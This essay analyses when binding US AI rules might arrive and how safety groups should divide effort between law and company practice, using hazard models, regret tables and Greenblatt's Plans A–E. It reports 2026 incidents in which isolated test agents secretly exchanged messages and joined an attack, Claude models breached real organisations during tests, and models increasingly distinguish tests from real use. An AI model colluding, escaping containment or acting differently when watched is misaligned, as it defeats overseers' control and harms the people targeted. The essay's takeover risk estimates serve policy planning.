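Stuart Russell has suggested that governments may need a catastrophe before they regulate AI, remarking that a Chernobyl-scale disaster might prompt them to act (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, February 2026). Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports a stronger claim from the head of an AI company, whom Russell wouldn't name. This executive told Russell that government would not step in before a disaster on that scale, and considered such a disaster the best case because the alternative was something larger and irreversible.

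The view is politically plausible. Before a disaster, the costs of a safety rule fall on a few companies that know exactly what they would lose, while the benefits go to people who will never learn that the rule saved them. After a disaster, legislators can name the victims. Russell's account of the companies also fits this view. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he says he believes the main AI chief executives want to disarm but can't do so alone because their investors would fire them. The same article notes that three earlier international AI summits had produced only voluntary agreements.

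But people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget those that didn't, so the pattern looks more reliable than it is. The executive's remark also reached the public third-hand, and the belief is convenient for someone who wants to keep building. To get a date from the pattern, a planner would have to guess when an AI disaster will happen, how large it will be, and how large it must be for Congress to act. Past disasters vary widely in size. Russell put Chernobyl at about 4,000 deaths and a trillion dollars in today's money, and COVID at 20 million deaths and 16 trillion dollars.

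If the executive is right, regulation will come only after AI has caused a catastrophe, and only if the catastrophe leaves people able to change course. A team that expects this can't count on regulation to prevent the first disaster.

Officials have acted on a test result at least once, before anyone had died. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model and the restricted version, Mythos 5, three days after release. Gilman reports that testing had shown alarming cyberattack capabilities. Russell also told him that the White House had begun quiet talks with the main developers about a system resembling the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. But officials lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models a couple of weeks later, and the order didn't bind other companies.

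### Counting votes

Lawyers who advise companies begin by asking who can block a bill. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) concludes that the new Democratic Congress can investigate, fund, delay and refuse, but probably can't enact a different AI policy without the president's signature. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and that bipartisan measures on children's online safety and chip exports have the best odds.

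Vote counts are more reliable than guesses about public opinion because the number of votes needed to overcome a filibuster or veto is fixed, and the number of seats each party holds rarely changes much between elections. Vote counts also help planners estimate a date. Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If he blocks strong rules until then, and his successor immediately signs some that become enforceable after 18 months, enforcement would begin in mid-2030, by which time AGI would already exist under Campos's short timelines.

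The method works badly when politicians change their minds. An opponent of regulation may support it after an incident close to home, and sponsors can attach AI provisions to defence or spending bills that a president is reluctant to veto. Vote counts in Congress also leave out the states. Lau and colleagues suggest states may move faster than Congress. They report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

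Predictions phrased like "may not become law" are also almost impossible to mark right or wrong. Barnett was more precise, writing a question on the prediction market Manifold that set out his conditions. To forecast when binding rules will arrive, a planner needs a question that specifies the duty, the authority that would enforce it and the first day that authority could impose a penalty. The question "Will Congress pass an AI safety law by 2028?" could resolve yes if Congress passed a statute that only required a report.

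### What the incidents of 2026 brought

Many people who expect binding rules to come late hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident short of catastrophe that moves governments to act. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was a serious candidate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking ability had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

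At the end of July, Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that companies disclosed further incidents in September, some involving government websites.

The AI Kill Switch Act was public by 23 July, soon after the OpenAI hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, including some meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of the safety bills. AP reports that the voluntary accord Trump signed with company leaders in September did not rule out later regulation.

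The table shows how little of this a developer has to obey.

| What officials did in 2026 | What it obliges a developer to do |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Suspend two models, until the government lifted the restrictions |
| Kill-switch bill in the House, July | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| Bipartisan talks on a Senate safety bill, September | Nothing unless a bill emerges and becomes law |
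| White House accord, September | Nothing that anyone can enforce |
| Request by House Democrats for incident reports within 48 hours | Nothing; a company can decline |
| Investigations promised for 2027 | Produce documents and witnesses if a committee issues subpoenas |

Only the June order stopped anyone from offering a model, and it came before the Hugging Face attack. The promised investigations could matter more than they appear to, because companies must answer subpoenas, which could reveal incidents they have not disclosed. But a company that answers truthfully can still release any model.

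It's also hard to tell which event produced which response. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Unnamed sources said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who issued a public warning, and not the attack in which 700 agents broke into a company. But Coxon resigned after a summer of alarming disclosures, and senators might have paid less attention to him without them.

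Public pressure may not lead to rules on frontier models either. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also protect households from data centers' electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring. Legislators from both parties could agree on a cost that voters see on their bills, but it is harder to campaign on an AI model's bad behavior in a test.

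### Which forecasts can be scored

Barnett was right that attention would last. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, rogue AI systems were still part of the political debate. But his numerical forecast is about rules, and it remains open until the end of 2034. None of the state laws described so far requires the kind of deception tests he had in mind. If a state did require them, people could still dispute whether a state law counts as rules "in the United States".

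If AGI doesn't arrive before 2030, Campos's 70% forecast can't be scored, even if Congress has done nothing by then. He also warned that his estimates had low resilience, meaning he expected new information to change them a good deal.

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm claim may never be fairly tested. An event after which almost nobody in power disputed the danger would refute it, but the lack of one so far proves little, because the claim covers the whole period until AGI. The executive's forecast is easier to refute, because a strong federal law passed without a disaster would be enough. The temporary order on Fable 5 weakens the claim that government won't step in at all, but it doesn't show whether government will legislate.

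So far in 2026, AI has received a great deal of attention, but Congress has not passed a federal safety statute. This is compatible with all these views. The next Congress could provide a better test. If it enacts strong duties without a disaster, the executive was wrong and Barnett's view becomes more plausible. If AI causes deaths and Congress still does nothing, both Barnett's view and the disaster view become harder to defend.

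### A simple hazard model

A planner who can't decide between these views can still use them to estimate the probability that binding rules will arrive in each year. In a comment on Campos's post, alexrjl objected that planning around a single timeline is hard to defend when the uncertainty is so large. The same applies to laws, so a probability for each year is a better forecast than "federal rules in 2029."

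The hazard rate, $h$, is the chance per unit of time that a law passes, given that it hasn't passed yet. In a short interval $dt$, the chance of enactment is $h\,dt$, so the chance $S$ that there is still no law shrinks according to $dS/dt = -hS$. Solving this for a hazard that may change over time gives

$$P(\text{law by } t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right).$$

The integral is the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the yearly rates if each stays constant for its year. If the hazard is 10% a year, the cumulative hazard over three years is 0.3, and the chance of enactment is $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or 26%. If an incident triples the hazard to 30% for one of those years, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.5 and the chance of enactment to 39%.

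If enforcement starts 18 months after enactment, only laws passed in the first 18 months will be enforced by the end of the third year. At the base rate, the cumulative hazard over those 18 months is 0.15, which gives a 14% chance of enforcement by then. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Hazard over three years | Enacted within three years | Enforceable within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year throughout | 26% | 14% |
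| Incident triples it in year one | 39% | 30% |
| Incident triples it in year two | 39% | 22% |
| Incident triples it in year three | 39% | 14% |

The date of the incident doesn't affect the chance that a law is signed within three years, but it greatly affects the chance that one is enforced by then. An incident in year three would come too late to lead to enforcement by that deadline. A team that is counting on an incident to bring about a law should therefore ask how soon it would have to happen, and whether anyone can shorten the 18-month delay.

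Under this model, five months without a federal law is weak evidence about whether warning shots work. If the July attack tripled the hazard from 10% to 30% a year, the chance of a law by early December would have been about 12%, compared with 4% if the attack had made no difference. Congress would probably have passed nothing in either case.

Barnett's forecast of a 60–90% chance over the roughly eleven years to the end of 2034 corresponds to a constant hazard of about 8–21% a year. At those rates, there was a 53–78% chance that the rules he forecast would not arrive in the first three years, so their absence so far is not strong evidence against his forecast. With eight years left, the same hazard implies a chance of about 49–81% by the end of 2034, so a forecaster who still gives 60–90% must think the hazard has risen.

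What matters in the end is whether enforcement begins before AI can cause a catastrophe. If that capability has a constant hazard $g$, the law has a constant hazard $h$, and enforcement lags enactment by $\ell$ years, then the chance of regulation in time is

$$P(\text{in time}) = e^{-g\ell}\,\frac{h}{h+g}.$$

The fraction is the chance that the law passes before the dangerous capability arrives, and the exponential is the chance that the capability then does not arrive before enforcement begins. With $h$ at 10% a year and $g$ at 20%, the law has a one in three chance of passing first. An 18-month lag between passage and enforcement lowers the chance of timely enforcement to 25%. Doubling $h$ would raise that to 37%, while removing the lag would raise it to 33%. With these numbers, working to pass a law sooner does slightly more good than working to have it enforced immediately, but a longer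 lag or a higher $g$ could reverse that.

The formula treats the two hazards as independent, but they probably aren't, because a sudden jump in capability could both bring the danger closer and frighten Congress into acting. The hazard of legislation also changes with the political calendar. It is low near the end of a Congress, when unfinished bills are about to expire, and could rise sharply when a new president takes office. The lag varies too, since a frightened Congress might write a law that takes effect immediately.

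A planner can allow for several routes to regulation by adding their hazards. If the annual hazard is 10% for a federal law and 15% for equivalent rules from the states together, the total is 25% a year, and the chance of at least one such law within three years is 53%. This again assumes independence, which would fail if a federal law displaced the state ones. Courts might be another route. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and a court order to that effect would bind the company without a new statute.

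### Forecasts that move the date

The model assumes that forecasters observe $h$ but don't influence it. This is slightly wrong for most people who plan AI safety work, because some of them help determine $h$, and their predictions affect how hard they try to influence it.

Barnett expected substantial AI regulation with or without the efforts of people worried about AI risk, so he advised them to work on making it thoughtful and well targeted. If he was wrong that regulation would come anyway, and enough advocates took his advice, fewer people would push for a law, and his confident forecast would have made regulation less likely.

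Campos's forecast that national policy would achieve little on short timelines could have been self-fulfilling. Because of it, he recommended working on companies' own governance and, with only 60% confidence, not publicising AGI risk to the general public. He worried that governments would learn how powerful AGI is and join the race to build it. But he also believed that the US government would act on extreme risks only with strong public support, which would have been harder to build if everyone had kept quiet. National policy would then have stayed weak, as he predicted. He limited the advice to a time when governments knew little about AGI, so it no longer applies.

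The effect could be large. Suppose, again for illustration, that the hazard is 10% a year if advocates keep working as they do now, 5% if most of them give up, and 15% if they work harder. The chance of enactment within three years would be 26% at the current level of effort, 14% if most gave up, and 36% if they worked harder. Two forecasters who disagree may therefore simply be assuming different amounts of effort by advocates.

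Companies have more influence than advocates do, and they can use it to hasten or delay regulation. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, reported Russell's complaint that the technology industry had held back regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens". Three years later, AP reported that many AI leaders said governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, though it was unclear how much oversight those leaders would accept. Planners should therefore treat an executive's forecast of government inaction partly as a sign of what the company intends to lobby for.

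Expecting binding rules to arrive late can also delay their enforcement. National Law Review advises companies to prepare for more scrutiny but not for a sudden federal AI code. That advice is sensible for any single company, but if all companies follow it, few will pay for outside audits before they have to. The audit industry will then stay small, and Congress will have to allow more time before an audit requirement takes effect.

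Public pessimism doesn't always delay law. If the sources LaCasse quotes are right, Coxon helped start a bipartisan bill by saying publicly that he was deeply pessimistic about where the industry was heading. Warnings about AI often combine the message that AI is dangerous, which can make people demand rules, with the message that rules are hopeless, which gives people a reason to work on something else.

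Because forecasts have these effects, people also have reasons to distort them. An advocate who wants senators to think a law is inevitable will overstate its chances, and a lobbyist who wants them to give up on it will understate them. A planner can reduce this problem by asking for two conditional forecasts, one of how likely a law is if advocates carry on as they are, and one of how likely it is if a particular group doubles its budget. The difference between the two estimates what the extra spending would achieve, which a single forecast can't show.

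For a small team inside a company, the two answers will be almost the same, so it can reasonably treat the date as something it doesn't control. The heads of frontier developers can't treat it that way, because whether Congress passes a law depends partly on how hard they ask for one. According to Gilman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop too, and a law is one way to make everyone else stop.

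## Choosing a strategy when the date is unknown

A forecast of when binding rules will arrive doesn't settle what anyone should work on. A planner also has to estimate how well each strategy would do if the law came in time, came late or never came. The basic rule is to weigh each of those results by the probability of its case. If $p_i$ is the probability of case $i$, and $r_i(s)$ is the risk of catastrophe in that case under strategy $s$, then the overall risk is

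$$R(s) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i(s),$$

and the planner picks the strategy with the lowest $R$.

Planners often break this rule by preparing only for the most likely case. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the mistake in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using forecasts of when AI will transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance of this at 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. The next term is the most likely, but anyone who prepared only for it would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan.

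### A worked example

Suppose a group of safety researchers and policy specialists can put all its effort into law, all into company practice, or half into each. Law-first work means drafting testing rules, training officials and helping auditors get started. Company-first work means building cheap safeguards and persuading developers to hold back models that fail tests. The table gives an invented risk of catastrophe for each strategy in each case.

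| Strategy | Law in time (40%) | Law late (40%) | Law never (20%) | Expected risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-first | 10% | 30% | 50% | 26% | 15 points |
| Company-first | 20% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| Split | 15% | 25% | 40% | 24% | 5 points |

Law-first work does very well if the law comes in time, because a good rule then binds every developer. If the law never comes, the group achieves little. The expected risk under law-first work is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 50 = 26\%$. The same calculation gives 25% for company-first work and 24% for the split.

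Regret is how much worse the chosen strategy does than the best one for the case that happened. If the law never comes, law-first work leaves a 50% risk when company-first work would have left 35%, so its regret is 15 percentage points. Company-first work has its largest regret, 10 points, when the law comes in time. Splitting the work between the two never has a regret of more than 5 points.

A planner who doesn't trust any forecast of legislation can choose the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret, since the calculation uses no probabilities. This is also the rule's weakness, because it would give the case where no law ever passes as much weight as the others even if that case had only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

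The example also shows how much knowing the date would help. With a perfect forecast, the group would choose the best strategy for each case, and its expected risk would be $0.4 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 25 + 0.2 \times 35 = 21\%$, three percentage points lower than with the split. The group would get the same reduction without a forecast if it could lower the split's risk in the "never" case from 40% to 25%.

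### How the answer changes with the odds

Keep the chance of late law at 40%, and let $p$ be the chance that law comes in time, which leaves $0.6 - p$ for never. The expected risks, in per cent, are then

$$\text{law-first: } 42 - 40p, \qquad \text{company-first: } 31 - 15p, \qquad \text{split: } 34 - 25p.$$

Company-first work is best when $p$ is below 0.30, the split is best from 0.30 to about 0.53, and law-first work is best above that.

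Company-first work does best at the 25% chance of timely enforcement from the earlier hazard model, and the split does best at the 37% that came from doubling the law's hazard. Both margins are under one percentage point, so a planner close to a threshold loses little by choosing the wrong side of it. Choosing law-first work at 25% would be a much bigger mistake, because it does almost five points worse than company-first work.

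The split has the lowest expected risk in this example only because returns diminish. In the "never" case, moving the first half of the group's effort from law to companies lowers the risk by ten points, and moving the second half lowers it by only five. In the "late" case, moving the first half lowers the risk by five points, and moving the second half doesn't lower it further. If returns were linear, with each half having the same effect, the split would leave risks of 15%, 27.5% and 42.5%. Its expected risk would be 25.5%, halfway between those of the other two strategies. With linear returns, the split's expected risk would be the average of the other two whatever the odds, so it could never be lower than both.

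The split would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 7.5 points. Someone who recommends "a bit of both" should therefore be able to say whether they expect diminishing returns or want to avoid the worst mistakes.

Some of this work plausibly has diminishing returns. The first few people who can explain a safety test to officials probably help more than the fiftieth, and a company will adopt the cheapest safeguards first. Other work achieves nothing until it is finished. Half the effort needed to pass a bill may produce no law, and an auditor can't use a half-finished standard. If both strategies worked this way, dividing effort between them could be worse than committing to either one.

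The example also assumes that the group can't influence the date. Suppose law-first work moved five points of probability from "never" to "in time". Its expected risk would fall from 26% to 24%, the same as the split's original risk. But if the split moved half as much probability, its risk would fall to about 23.4%, which is still lower. Anyone who thinks advocacy has a large effect on Congress should include that effect in the calculation, because it can easily be bigger than the differences in the table.

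### Why the likeliest case may not deserve the most effort

Leverage is how much a given effort changes the outcome in a particular case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates leverage from probability. Effort should go where leverage multiplied by probability is large, so an unlikely case can deserve more attention than a likely one.

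In the worked example, the choice of strategy depends on the least likely case. Switching from law-first to company-first work raises the risk by 10 percentage points if law comes in time, lowers it by 5 if law is late, and lowers it by 15 if law never comes. Weighted by probability, these changes are +4, −2 and −3, so company-first work has the lower expected risk by 1 point. The "never" case is half as likely as the "late" case but changes the expected risk more. A planner who dropped it as too unlikely and gave the other two cases even odds would get an expected risk of 20% for law-first work and 22.5% for company-first work, and would choose law-first work instead.

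Forethought's note concerns the timing of AI progress rather than regulation. It compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue for putting the most effort into the earliest date because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is higher. The note counters that later dates allow more time for money, staff and understanding to grow. It also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, since preventing one is worth more if what follows is better.

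Two Forethought researchers estimated that this future would be roughly 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, largely because a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power. On those figures, and leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could lower it there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could plausibly meet that bar, but the case is weaker for funders, because new organisations and researchers take years to absorb large sums.

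The researchers admit that their estimates could have put 2027 ahead if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. The method is more useful than the ratio, and it can also be applied to the date of regulation.

If strong rules arrive in time, companies will have to hire safety staff and governments will have to hire inspectors, so one extra person may add little. Each person could matter more if rules never arrive, because far fewer people will be doing the work, but only if companies can control dangerous AI without a law. If the risk without a law were 90% whatever anyone did inside a company, safety work there would have almost no effect on it, and even a planner who thought a timely law unlikely should work on making one succeed.

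How easily people can change course also matters. A company team that has built good safeguards can offer them to a regulator if a law passes unexpectedly, but a team that has only waited for a law can't build safeguards in the week after a dangerous model appears. This favours starting with company work, but only up to a point, because some preparations for law have to happen in sequence. Somebody has to write an audit standard before auditors can train on it, and hiring more people in the final year won't speed up that process much.

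### A ladder of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts strategies for reducing the risk from misaligned AI by how much political will they need. Misaligned AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Political will here means how much a government or company will give up to reduce AI risk. More political will gives more lead time, which is the time a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

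| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with slow and controlled AI development |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months of lead time |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

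Plans C and D both end in a handoff, in which people pass the remaining safety research, and eventually much else, to AI systems they have some reason to trust. A company following Plan C would aim to get there quickly, even if the result were "janky". The team in Plan D would try to get as much useful research as possible from AI models before a handoff that is only plausibly safe. Under Plan E nobody can do even this, so the remaining job is to create more political will.

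Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plans A and B need governments to act before AI becomes uncontrollable, so they resemble the case where law comes in time. Plans C and D can go ahead without any new law.

Plan A is the safest, but Greenblatt recommends that most effort go to Plans C and D, based on both how likely and how dangerous each plan is. He stresses the role of company staff and leaders, who would have to carry out both plans. Work on a plan can have high leverage because the world will probably end up following that plan and much of its danger is still avoidable.

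### Do the probabilities drive the conclusion?

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. It reuses his plan letters but defines them somewhat differently. Plan B, for instance, now involves sabotaging China's AI programme. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the odds that five of the authors give each plan. This explainer, written with AI help and published on a consulting firm's site, is a second-hand source but detailed enough for a rough test.

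The table multiplies the five authors' odds by Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk. His figure for Plan A is from 2025, and those for C and D are from *AI 2040*. The last column shows how many percentage points each plan contributes to the total takeover risk.

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Greenblatt's takeover risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–15% | 7% | 0.2–1 point |
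| C | 10–20% | 20% | 2–4 points |
| D | 25–50% | 45% | 11–23 points |

If a programme of work could remove a tenth of the risk in any one plan, using it on Plan D would lower total risk by at least 1.1 points, compared with at most 0.4 for Plan C and about 0.1 for Plan A. With Plan C at 20%, the odds of Plan D would have to fall below 9% before C was the better target. The lowest figure any of the five authors gives for Plan D is 25%, and Greenblatt's own is 28%. His recommendation to work on Plan D therefore holds across a wide range of estimates.

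The same arithmetic gives less support to Plan C. If Plan E had even a 10% chance, it would contribute 7.5 points, more than Plan C does. The arithmetic also depends heavily on the assumption that work removes a tenth of the risk under every plan. That is probably too generous for Plan E, where hardly anyone would use the research.

A better argument for Plan C is that people can turn Plan D into it by persuading the leading company to spend its lead on safety. On Greenblatt's figures, this lowers takeover risk by 25 percentage points, from 45% to 20%. Moving from Plan C to Plan A lowers it by at most another 13 points, to his earlier estimate of 7%. The further reduction may be almost nothing, since the *AI 2040* authors' individual estimates of the risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%.

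Eli Lifland, another co-author, takes the opposite view. Hamamoto reports that Lifland puts takeover risk at 75% under Plan D, 60% under Plan C and 28% under Plan A. By these estimates, moving from D to C lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, and moving from C to A lowers it by 32. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers.

This disagreement matters more than the odds of each plan. Starting from Plan D, reaching A would save 38 points on Greenblatt's original figures and 47 on Lifland's. Greenblatt should prefer to push for C if the same effort would shift at least 1.5 times as much probability towards C as towards A. For Lifland, the threshold is about 3.1 times. Even if they agreed on how likely each plan is and how easy each is to bring about, they could reasonably work on different ones.

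*AI 2040* also has a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation and measures such as export controls gain at least two months, and gives it an 8–25% chance. Lifland puts takeover risk at 55% under C+, compared with 60% under Plan C, which has no such regulation. If he is right, a national law that gains only a few months would change little, so someone campaigning for one should care a great deal about what it requires.

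Sources differ on the odds of Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give the authors' range for Plan A "or something like it" as 5–20%. Hamamoto gives 3–15%. Even at 20%, Plan A would contribute only 1.4 points on Greenblatt's estimate of its risk, so the ranking in the table wouldn't change.

A plan can be worth working towards even if it is unlikely to happen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a newsletter's survey of the debate, quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A isn't likely but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. This is compatible with his 2025 advice, because helping people cope under Plan D is a different job from trying to get them out of it.

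### Plans that fail if one condition fails

A conjunctive plan works only if all its conditions hold. California's SB 1047 had at least five such conditions. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the plan would have had only a 33% chance of working ($0.8^5$). Raising each condition's chance to 90% would raise the plan's chance to 59%.

This calculation often underestimates a plan's chance of success, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A state that can recruit good officials can probably also tell good auditors from bad ones. If all five conditions depended entirely on one cause that had an 80% chance of occurring, the plan would also have an 80% chance of success.

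The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first thought of *AI 2040* that "too many low probability things have to go right", as quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He then realised that he had taken this to mean the plan was unrealistic, when it might only mean that the problem is hard. Listing the conditions a plan depends on shows how likely it is to fail, but a planner still needs to know whether any alternative is less likely to fail.

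One alternative is a breadth-first plan, which has several routes to success, so that one can still work if another is blocked. Suppose a group pursues a federal law, state laws and company commitments, and each has a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%.

Protections that fail independently of one another are hard to get. Many researchers hope that several imperfect protections will together be enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven technical safety methods against seven conditions in which methods can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If every method failed under exactly the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

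Legal and company strategies can fail for the same reason. All three routes in the example might rely on tests that can tell whether a model is dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Suppose the tests have a 60% chance of working, each route has a 50% chance of success if they work, and every route fails if they don't. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to $0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^3)$, or about 53%. Adding more routes that rely on the tests could never raise it above 60%. Beyond a certain point, the group would do better to improve the tests or find a route that doesn't need them, such as limits on computing power.

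Published plans vary in breadth, and a plan that considers several futures can still depend on a narrow series of steps within one of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers four possible futures and what could go well in each. It then concentrates on one, in which governments build the means to switch off dangerous AI development and then halt it. That future depends on several steps, and the report's open questions about them include how to win different actors' support, how to use controls on chips to enforce a long moratorium, and which computing power to monitor after a halt begins.

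*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* proposes a looser approach with four kinds of work, which are alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security. It argues that "any and all" of them can improve the odds, and that this is about as much of a plan as people need for now. That is reassuring for someone who can't predict the law, since none of the four has to wait for the others. But they may depend on each other more than the essay implies. A careful company's restraint achieves less if thieves can copy its model, and in that situation information security is necessary for success.

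A plan can also be useful when people carry out only part of it. Greenblatt argues that this is true of Plan A, because verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop development altogether. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. The first step would then no longer depend on China's agreement.

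Every extra route a group pursues takes people and money from the others. Spreading out is often still worthwhile when each route has diminishing returns. But when a route achieves nothing below a certain size, a group that divides its resources among five routes may fail at all five.

### One person and a whole field

The worked example describes a group big enough to change the risk by several percentage points. An individual who agrees with all of its numbers shouldn't necessarily split their time between law and company work. It takes years to learn how to draft a rule that courts will uphold, or to gain enough trust inside a company to delay a product, so someone who spends half their time on each may never get good at either. A field can reach the mix it wants by having some people specialise in law and others in company work.

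What one person should do depends on what others are already doing. In the example, a field that worked only on law would have an expected risk of 26%. Moving half its people to company work would lower the risk to 24%, but moving all of them would lower it only to 25%. So if nearly everyone works on law or nearly everyone works in companies, the next person would probably do more good by choosing the other, even if their view of the date is not unusual.

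The choice of strategy also depends on a person's skills and position. An engineer at a frontier developer can influence a release next month, while a legislative lawyer would need to retrain first. Likewise, Forethought gives different advice to funders and to researchers who can start today, even though both face the same scenarios.

Work that takes years to have an effect needs a discount for the chance that it comes too late. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He sees a one in five chance that AI transforms the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A five-year project therefore needs to be only 25% more valuable than an immediate one to match its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be their best option about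 half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

Training a generation of AI auditors might take years to produce results. Someone who expects regulation sooner would discount the project more heavily. If it had an even chance of being too late, it would have to be twice as valuable as work that produces results now to be equally worthwhile. Safety work may also be more neglected today than it will be in five years, which is another reason to do useful work now.

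For the field as a whole, Ord recommends a portfolio of both fast and slow projects. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI that arrives early, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a good picture of the whole portfolio. People choosing between law and company work face the same problem. If several hundred of them read that company work is neglected and all move there, the field could end up with too many people in company work, even though each person made a sensible decision with the information available.

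Funders are in the best position to correct this. They see many applications at once and can move next year's money more easily than a lawyer or engineer can change careers. People choosing their first job have similar freedom, so they should pay more attention to what the field lacks than someone with ten years' experience in one part of it should.

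## Strategies that count on governments acting in time

People who work on AI law can try to improve the rules, if they expect governments to regulate AI anyway, or try to make strong rules possible, if they expect governments to do too little otherwise. Both approaches are fully effective only if the rules can be enforced before AI systems are able to cause a catastrophe.

Let $a$ be the chance that strong rules arrive in time, and $w$ the chance that they then work. The chance that law prevents a catastrophe is $aw$. If $a$ is 75% and $w$ is 30%, raising $w$ by ten percentage points adds 7.5 points to $aw$, while raising $a$ by ten adds only 3. If $a$ is 10% instead, raising $w$ by ten points adds only 1 point, while raising $a$ by ten still adds 3. So if both are equally hard to raise, effort should go to whichever is lower.

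Matthew Barnett forecasts a 60–90% chance of sensible US rules by the end of 2034, which supports a high $a$ only for someone who expects dangerous AI after that date. A person who shares his confidence in Congress but expects dangerous AI in 2029 has a low $a$ and should probably not take his advice.

### Improving rules that will come anyway

Barnett wanted advocates to work on making regulation well targeted, and he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example of a poorly targeted law. Its ban on breaking digital locks also applied to people who study whether the locks are secure. In 2001 the recording industry threatened Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had found flaws in a scheme for protecting music. He withdrew his paper from a conference, though he presented it later that year. The law had only narrow exceptions for encryption research and security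 testing, and a broader exemption for good-faith security research did not take effect until 2016.

A careless AI law could do the same to outside testers, who often find a model's weaknesses by trying to get past its safeguards. Congress could do this unintentionally by banning tampering with safeguards without making an exception for testers.

Preventing such mistakes requires draft legislation that is ready before the vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation by August 2026. Legislators in a hurry tend to start from existing text, so a group that wants different rules needs its own draft, including the definitions.

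The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives a good reason to settle definitions early. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents must be reported. The institute expects similar trouble with the phrase "critical safety incident" in a proposed framework for frontier AI. A drafting group could check which of the 2026 breaches each candidate definition would have covered. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the attack began inside a test.

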